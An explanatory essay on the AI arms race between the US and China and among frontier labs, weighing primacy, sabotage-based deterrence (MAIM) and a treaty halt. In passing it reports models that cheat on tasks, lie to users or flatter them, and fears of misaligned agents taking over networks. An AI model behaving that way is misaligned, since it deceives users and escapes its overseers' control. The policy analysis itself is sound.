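# Arms races in advanced computing and AI, and whether agreements can halt them

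## The race in advanced computing and the concepts needed to judge it

The arms race in advanced computing and artificial intelligence (AI) is a competition, among states and among companies, to build the largest computers and the most capable AI systems. In any arms race, each side builds more because the other does, and there is no agreed end point. Britain and Germany competed in battleships this way before 1914. Several people who run the leading AI companies say publicly that they fear the result of going too fast, but they go fast anyway because a rival may. Governments reason about each other in much the same way. Officials, executives and researchers disagree about whether an agreement could halt or slow the race.

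In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as having "a real competitive cost", and adds that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards. OpenAI could pause only its own work. A government considering restraints on its own developers faces the same problem with a foreign government, with military security at stake as well as sales.

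### Who competes, and for what

The rivalry among states is mainly between the United States and China. The leading American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Leading Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached are called frontier developers.

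Companies compete first for revenue. Amazon, which rents computing power to AI companies, told investors in October 2026 that its cloud division could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Governments care more about military advantage, especially in attacking and defending computer networks, and about scientific standing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, links the commercial and national contests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

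One further prize has no close parallel in battleships: AI that speeds up AI research. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, since each generation of models helps to build the next. If it works well, a lead of a few months could widen on its own, and a developer that waits could lose more than the time it spent waiting. At the far end of the process lies superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. (US government documents of late 2026 also use "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general.)

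### The scale in late 2026

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Four American companies pay for much of it. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026) tracks their forecasts of capital spending, which is money spent on buildings, chips and other long-lasting assets.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
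|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion more, which brings the five companies' total to as much as $828 billion. By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, but companies have still told investors to expect higher capital spending in 2027.

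These sums do not by themselves prove an arms race. Some of the money has nothing to do with frontier models (Amazon assigns only "the majority" of its total to the cloud division), and Amazon says its cloud spending is a response to customers who want more capacity than it has. A company would build whether it feared its rivals or was confident of demand. But the only cut in the October forecasts, $5 billion at Microsoft, was due to late deliveries by suppliers, so it is not a sign of restraint.

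Data centres give a more physical measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research group that works from satellite images, permits and company statements, put the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second at about 946 megawatts, but the gap is too small to settle the order, because Epoch AI expects about one estimate in five to miss the true value by more than a factor of 1.4. The growth is much clearer. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that would multiply it about elevenfold in two years. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States, so the figures describe the American build-out far better than the Chinese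 one.

The pace of model progress is harder to put in one number. According to the chronology in *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary on Anthropic, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two further models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Releases seven weeks apart show how fast products reach customers, but give little evidence of how much better each one is. Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI now helps to build AI. He sees unreleased models that outsiders do not, but he also sells models and was arguing for a slowdown, so his claim needs support from independent measurement.

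### Why each side builds because the other does

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the standard account of how such competitions arise between states. In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so the other side responds in kind. If the United States trains a model to find weaknesses in its own power grid, for example, China has to assume that the same model can find weaknesses in China's. The competition can start even if neither government has hostile intentions.

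Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Building alone would give Britain a defensive advantage, at considerable cost, or Russia an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson favored building, because the outcome to avoid was a Russian line with no British one. Jervis observes that he never mentioned a fourth possibility, that neither side would build. An arms agreement is meant to make that outcome possible.

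Theorists use two simple games to show when rivals can cooperate. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. Two AI developers could face the same choice. Each would prefer both going slowly to both racing, but each does best by racing while the other goes slowly, and worst by going slowly while the other races, so both race. Promising to go slowly doesn't change this, because each would gain by breaking the promise, and would gain more if the other kept it.

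The *stag hunt* resembles the prisoner's dilemma but has a different remedy. Jervis compares states to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part, though any of them could leave to chase a rabbit. A share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that another is about to. Reliable information about the others may therefore be enough to keep the group together, whereas the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for betrayal or repeated dealings in which they can retaliate.

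Whether the AI race resembles a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what the players believe about the risks and rewards of winning. A developer who thinks a badly controlled superintelligence would ruin its maker along with everyone else has no reason to want to reach it alone and early, and is in something like a stag hunt. One who thinks the danger is small and the winner's advantage would last is in a prisoner's dilemma. Formal models quantify these beliefs, while Jervis concludes qualitatively that cooperation becomes more likely as the harm from being cheated and the gain from cheating fall, as the benefits of cooperation and the harm from mutual rivalry rise, and as each side comes to expect the other to cooperate.

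### What makes an AI agreement hard to keep

Jervis adds that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions depend on technology and geography. The United States once refused to discuss limits on its fortifications in Hawaii, arguing that they could not threaten Japan. But states can dispute such distinctions even for forts and guns, as Germany did in 1932 when it claimed that France's border forts were offensive.

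AI does badly on the second condition because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or a thief exploit it. A data centre training a medical model looks the same from outside as one training a weapon. It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, but he also counts the same kinds of system among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI.

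The parties to any limit therefore need verification, a way for each to check that the others comply. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. An example of the problem came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The commentator still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. Legal penalties for false statements and evaluators with inside access are both forms of verification, but neither has an obvious counterpart between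 rival governments.

Verification has to be quick as well as accurate because a party might attempt breakout, a rapid move, open or secret, from compliance to the forbidden capability before the others can respond. A state that had accepted a limit on training might quietly link data centres it already owned and train a larger model in a few months. Dual use makes breakout faster because the hardware needed for the forbidden work is already in place for permitted work. Publication can make the result permanent. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, people with suitable hardware can run and alter it, and the parties to a treaty cannot recall the copies.

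### Two races under different law

American companies compete under the same legal system, so Congress could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI with one statute, and courts could enforce it. Beijing has comparable power over Chinese developers. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and it describes versions that differ in how strongly they compel developers to do so. In the weakest version, a developer pauses because of public pressure alone. In stronger versions, developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions, or hire one auditor to test all their models and stop together if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

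Governments could use the law to end the companies' race, but the law also makes it harder for the companies to end it themselves. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and *Coordinated Pausing* names it as a main obstacle. Amodei likewise expects that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Companies can still freely compete on caution. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a safer company wins recruits and customers and its rivals copy it, but he grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the strategy on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example draws others into the race to build it as well as the race to be safer.

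States have no common government above them, a condition Jervis calls anarchy. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would therefore last only as long as each preferred keeping it to breaking it, and the two would have to enforce it themselves by inspecting, retaliating or withdrawing. States can also act against a rival without its consent. The United States uses export controls, laws that forbid the sale of specified goods to specified countries or require a license for it, to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from China.

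The race between companies and the race between countries intensify each other, because a company facing a domestic limit can object that the limit does not apply to foreign developers. The race between companies is less hostile, though. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceX. Companies that rent their most valuable equipment to rivals have ties that could support a common rule, while the United States and China have been cutting such ties.

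### Halt, pacing and cap

People who argue about "stopping AI" often have different agreements in mind. A halt stops advances altogether, as a treaty against any further training of frontier models would. Pacing slows them, as in Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve its successor. A cap forbids going beyond a set level until certain conditions are met. OpenAI proposes a series of capability thresholds that developers may not cross until they show sufficient safeguards, and an evolving cap on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

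An argument against one of these may not apply to the others. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same essay asks for a slowdown. A reader who thinks pacing is just a milder word for halting will think he contradicts himself.

Actual proposals also mix the aims. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project defines pacing as control over when developers in one country, or across the world, build AIs more capable than a stated level. This definition of a speed limit includes a capability level, which is the defining feature of a cap. Under Amodei's legislative plan, as reported in Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026), authorities could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards fall short of what its capability requires. If no developer knew how to build adequate safeguards, that rule would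 work as a halt until one did.

Each aim requires a different kind of verification. To verify a halt, inspectors need to be able to detect any large training run, while for a pacing rule they need trustworthy dates. A cap requires an agreed measure of whatever it limits. One possible measure is the size of the training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), which inspectors could estimate from chips and time, though better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. OpenAI prefers perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and has published its own figures despite their value to competitors. OpenAI would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, and it accepts that applying such standards will take judgement. Rivals who distrust each other will find it harder to agree on those judgements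 than on a number.

Five views of the race differ on these points. Advocates of primacy hold that the United States and its allies are safest if they stay ahead, and that a binding limit would give up their lead. Advocates of deterrence would forgo a treaty and rely on threats, such as threats to sabotage a rival's data centres, to keep any state from recklessly pursuing superintelligence. Advocates of a halt argue that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so only an enforced international ban would protect anyone, including the winner. Supporters of pacing think a ban is unachievable and unwise, and seek delays and safeguards that competitors could accept while still competing. Sceptics argue that talk of a race exaggerates both what the technology will do and how similar the American and Chinese goals for it are.

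## The case for staying ahead or deterring rivals instead of seeking agreement

Supporters of primacy and supporters of deterrence both doubt that a treaty on AI would hold. That doubt dates back to at least the early 1990s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected machines to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and concluded that governments could not prevent it.

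Vernor Vinge argued that each advance in automation gives whoever adopts it such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. Forbidding such advances by law, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first", because the law would restrain only the people who obeyed it.

Vinge wrote about laws and customs and did not discuss a treaty under which states inspect one another. He did not recommend racing either, since he thought human extinction was one possible result. By the same reasoning, he thought rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it less capable than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Anyone who uses his argument against bans has to explain why a leader under the same competitive pressure would be careful.

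### The claim that China would sign and cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes how the Trump administration turned away from limits in 2025. In February, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". These reasons are mainly economic and would apply even if China had no AI industry, so they do little to show that an agreement with China would fail.

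Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, make that second argument themselves. They complain that the administration's AI plan of July 2025 mentions China only twice. They argue that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party made sure nobody enforced it in China. They also argue that Beijing knows it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down.

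Their second reason does not depend on cheating, and it can support the opposite conclusion. A state that is behind has a motive to accept a real limit as well as a sham one, because a real limit keeps the leader from pulling further ahead.

### Four premises

The case against agreement rests on four premises: the winner of the race gains a large advantage, inspectors would miss cheating, so many actors could build the technology that no treaty could bind them all, and some parties would comply with a treaty less than others. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

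Dario Amodei illustrates the first premise in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes conflicting views on such claims. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would reduce the winner's advantage. To overcome a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. It could not test either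 under real conditions, and the rival could respond with decoys, random movements, systems cut off from networks and other ways of delivering a bomb.

If Fearon is right, coming second would harm a country but not destroy it, so there would be less reason to cheat or to attack the leader. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, points out that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough were impossible. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He expects this advice to only partly work, because AI companies attract investment by overselling AGI.

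On detection, Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can serve a lawyer, an email fraudster and a protein designer in one day, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. According to a note at the end of their paper, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of them, so the argument carries less weight as independent expert testimony than the byline suggests. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are so alike and so entangled that any inspection good enough to catch cheating would also expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to set standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable.

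Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is more hopeful, because frontier training needs large stocks of chips, and data centres and their power use are hard to hide. He grants that knowing where the chips are would not reveal what they are being used for.

Dodge and Hochberg's policy fits poorly with their pessimism about inspection. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, which they think could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years. That requires officials to know where chips go. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could use the same records to estimate how much computing power each side has. Dodge and Hochberg also suggest that smuggling is common, citing Singapore's 2025 charges against three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips. If they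 are right, smuggling makes it harder to keep chips from China as well as to verify an agreement.

The third premise is that Vinge's "someone else" exists. Few actors can lead for now, and Brundage traces most advanced AI hardware to a handful of firms, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. But many more actors can follow the leaders. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, reportedly cost under $6 million to train and was good enough for many tasks that had needed American frontier models. A treaty among a few governments could therefore bind today's leaders, but more actors will become able to reach any fixed level of capability.

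The fourth premise concerns Beijing's intentions, since nobody doubts that it could control Chinese developers. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China comes from trade agreements, and they say China takes the benefits of these agreements while blocking enforcement. Their arms-control examples are the Soviet Union and interwar Germany, which was bound by the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to act. Better inspectors would therefore have made little difference, and the case does not show that inspection fails.

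### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

If no agreement will hold, a country might still get ahead and use the time gained. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States needed a comfortable lead over China so that it could give up part of that lead to work on safety at the most dangerous stage. Amodei proposed an international version in *Machines of Loving Grace* that October, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and deny rivals the same equipment. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining.

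In 2026 Amodei still wants the coalition, and he wants it to work on defence, medical regulation and safeguards against AI-powered repression as well. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. He also wants much stricter rules at home. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this system to aircraft certification.

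The US government has embraced the goal of leading more readily than the idea of using a lead to slow down. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, endorses open-weight models, which Chinese developers can also download. Amodei credits a later executive order with moving "incrementally" towards a greater government role. Dodge and Hochberg would not slow down at all, because they think going as fast as possible is the only way to keep the lead.

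The size of a country's lead limits how long it can wait for the sake of caution without being caught. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in the spring of 2025. If China kept up its own speed, a six-month lead would leave time for two or three of the waits in Amodei's more recent pacing proposal, which would last 60 to 90 days each. After that, the United States would have to slow China down, for example with chip controls, or persuade it to wait too, which would require the kind of agreement that the strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

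Brundage doubts that anyone under competitive pressure would use a lead for safety work. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do. He says companies once held some models back for many months, whereas outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks. He sees no sign that companies are fixing more known faults before release, as they should be if testing were faster only because they had become better at it. He points to OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

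His evidence comes from companies, and a national lead does not protect a company from its domestic rivals. Anthropic may be months ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still fear that OpenAI will release something next week. Supporters of the strategy can best reply that a law can make all American developers wait together. Amodei's mandatory tests would do that, and the delay would reduce the American lead over China rather than any one company's market share. Voluntary restraint is also possible, as OpenAI's September pause showed, but it depends on each company's willingness to accept the disadvantage.

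A law would not protect America's lead from theft. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Brundage cites RAND research indicating that frontier companies were years away from reliable protection against the most capable state hackers. Whoever stole a model would gain months of progress at once, so security has to come before any plan to use up the lead.

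Some researchers deny that caution makes a country lose its lead. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats the competition as a marathon as well as a sprint. Success in the marathon depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in managing those risks could let a country that lost the sprint pull ahead later. That gives a government a selfish reason to invest in safety. It also weakens the first premise, because the winner's lead may not be permanent.

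Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that going faster may be safer. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the crises between 1945 and 1962. Shortening that period would leave less time for a fatal mistake, and AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react. Her argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, for example through published tests and the scale of computing. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may lose by doing so. Since racing gives both sides reasons for secrecy, speed alone would not bring the stability she describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis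 over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that expects to lose the race could also threaten to disable its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposes a strategy based on this threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the strategy *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

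Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the reasoning from China's side. Superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other state. China would rather risk war than accept American domination, so it would threaten to sabotage any American project that came close to building it. The United States would hold back, because it would rather give up some AI development than fight China. The same reasoning works with the countries reversed, so the two would settle into a peace in which neither builds superintelligence.

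*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the means of disruption as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that states should escalate in steps, because an early, limited disruption lets a state warn a rival that it has gone too far while there is still time to talk.

For the threat to work, each side has to see what the other is building, judge when it becomes dangerous, and be able to disrupt it. The other side has to believe that it would. Each side also has to leave its own projects open to disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja think the technology of 2025 met most of these conditions. Frontier training depended on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories had lax security, and a powerful state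 could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

They insist on the differences from nuclear deterrence as much as on the likeness:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like an imminent threat |
| The response | Retaliation after the attack | Disruption before the project succeeds |
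| Must the target know who acted? | Yes, to strike back at the right country | No, since the risk of disruption deters either way |
| The aim | To prevent nuclear war indefinitely | To gain some years, until states can verify limits |

These differences resolve some objections. Wildeford and Delaney object, for instance, that a state might be unable to identify its attacker or strike back, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. Other objections concern conditions that MAIM does require.

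The first is a recognisable red line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as too much. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. But Amodei says AI already helps to build AI, so a rival would still have to judge when that help had become full autonomy, a change that would also happen in small steps.

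Hendrycks and Khoja add that a deterrent can work without specifying exactly what would trigger retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by bringing down the power grid. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat, from the US nuclear posture review of 2018, to argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American data centre. Both inferences are reasonable, but together they pose a problem for MAIM. The better the United States deters cyberattacks on its infrastructure, the less it has to fear from Chinese sabotage of its AI projects. A missile strike would carry an even greater risk of nuclear war.

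Hendrycks and Khoja reply to general concerns about escalation by saying that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states with poor information about their rivals would be tempted to attack early even without a theory of deterrence, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make such attacks less likely. They consider a bid for total dominance to be the aggressive act, and expect norms to change as governments come to agree. This argument is persuasive if governments already believe that superintelligence would bring dominance. If they don't, a doctrine that justifies sabotaging large training runs could create some of the fear it is meant to manage.

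AI projects could become even harder to monitor as technology changes. Developers might spread training across many smaller sites or hide a data centre underground, and even a visible project might reveal little about how capable its models are. Developers could also rebuild a damaged site or move the work elsewhere. At present, the largest data centres are conspicuous enough for Epoch AI to track with satellite images, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

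Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to stop its project, since stopping loses the project for certain and carrying on loses it only if the sabotage succeeds. Suppose that finishing is worth V, sabotage succeeds with probability p, and the money and risk of war involved in carrying on amount to a loss of c. Carrying on is then worth (1 − p)V − c and stopping is worth nothing, so the state stops only if c is larger than (1 − p)V. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, c must be more than a tenth of V for the state to stop. The belief that finishing is enormously valuable gives rivals their reason to sabotage, but it also makes the racing state harder to deter.

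Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat should target the most dangerous methods and leave safer ones alone. The racing state then has a slower but still valuable alternative to a recursion, so a smaller threat can be enough to deter it. They add that defending a project against sabotage diverts money and effort from research, so the threat slows a determined rival even if the rival never stops.

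Several RAND researchers share this fear of attack but recommend the opposite remedy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth attempting. They model this on Cold War efforts to stabilise the nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, in place of threats of preventive war. A government cannot fully adopt both resilience and MAIM, because MAIM needs AI projects to stay fragile. Mueller doubts that the United States could keep its projects fragile on purpose, because they are large, have many backups and belong mostly to private companies.

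### Sabotage as a way to enforce an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce, with sabotage not meant as a permanent substitute. They argue that rivals who distrust each other are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect a breach and stop it. Under MAIM, states would already be watching one another's projects and able to interrupt them. They could begin with espionage and the capacity for sabotage, and later add agreed inspections and devices that report where chips are. States have little reason to accept inspections today, but they might prefer them to a contest of spying and sabotage.

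Letting each side disable a data centre that the other uses to breach the agreement would partly answer the claim that China would sign and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg fear that American law would bind American companies while nothing bound Chinese ones. This penalty would apply to both countries and would not depend on either's courts. It would require the resolve to act against a violator, which was missing when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and disabling a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would take more resolve than confronting Germany in the 1920s.

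Enforcement by sabotage would also require the United States to leave its own projects exposed. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would fortify its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would keep a decisive American victory possible, but China would be unable to check whether the United States was keeping to a limit.

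## The case for halting development by treaty

Some people who share Vernor Vinge's fear of superhuman machines think governments could still prevent them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up work on technologies able to copy themselves. He thought the history of the atomic bomb showed how such work can become hard to stop, and wanted scientists to think harder about the consequences before they invented anything similar. Joy said his unease began when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

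In March 2023 thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed one. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a shorter statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to stop anything. Elon Musk, who had signed the March letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

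The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March letter, released a stronger demand on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". One of them stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. By June 2026 the institute reported about 134,000 signatures.

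Voters may be sympathetic too. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited for the time being. But campaigners published the poll, and it provides little evidence of what voters would give up for a ban.

### Why winning might be worth nothing

MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, comparing the race to a car heading for a cliff: "if you win the race, you fall off the edge". Advocates of a halt expect that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. If they are right, no country would gain from building it first, and the United States and China would each want to stop for its own sake. Neither would have to like the other or care about the other's citizens, though each would need good evidence that the other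 had stopped.

The most detailed plan for such a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that engineers don't write a modern model's behaviour line by line. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers, which nobody can set by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. The researchers expect control to get harder as models improve, until a failure could be impossible to recover from. They are extrapolating from faults in existing models to superintelligence.

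Scher and colleagues' argument does not depend on that extrapolation being certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. They argue that a 10% risk is far higher than regulators tolerate in the nuclear industry.

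At a 10% risk of catastrophe, though, the winner would probably still benefit. Suppose that a government values winning alone at W more than a joint halt, and considers catastrophe worse than a joint halt by L. It prefers the halt only if 0.1L is greater than 0.9W, which means it must think catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people would say that about extinction. But a government that puts the risk at one in a thousand would need to think catastrophe more than 999 times as bad, and it may well choose to keep racing. Much of the disagreement over a halt is therefore about the size of the risk.

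Stopping alone does not remove the danger if somebody else continues. Scher and colleagues, like Wildeford and Delaney, estimate that the United States leads China by about six months. An agreement between those two countries alone might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

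The 2025 signatories did not say how their prohibition would work. In a version of their paper presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one answer. It sets limits on the size of each training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
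| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Developers in the middle band would have to show inspectors their code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, such as for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. The authors would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They regard the exact numbers as guesses to be revised in negotiation.

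The draft's ceiling on training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low. DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Many of them were open-weight, so the draft would restrict how much further anyone may train them.

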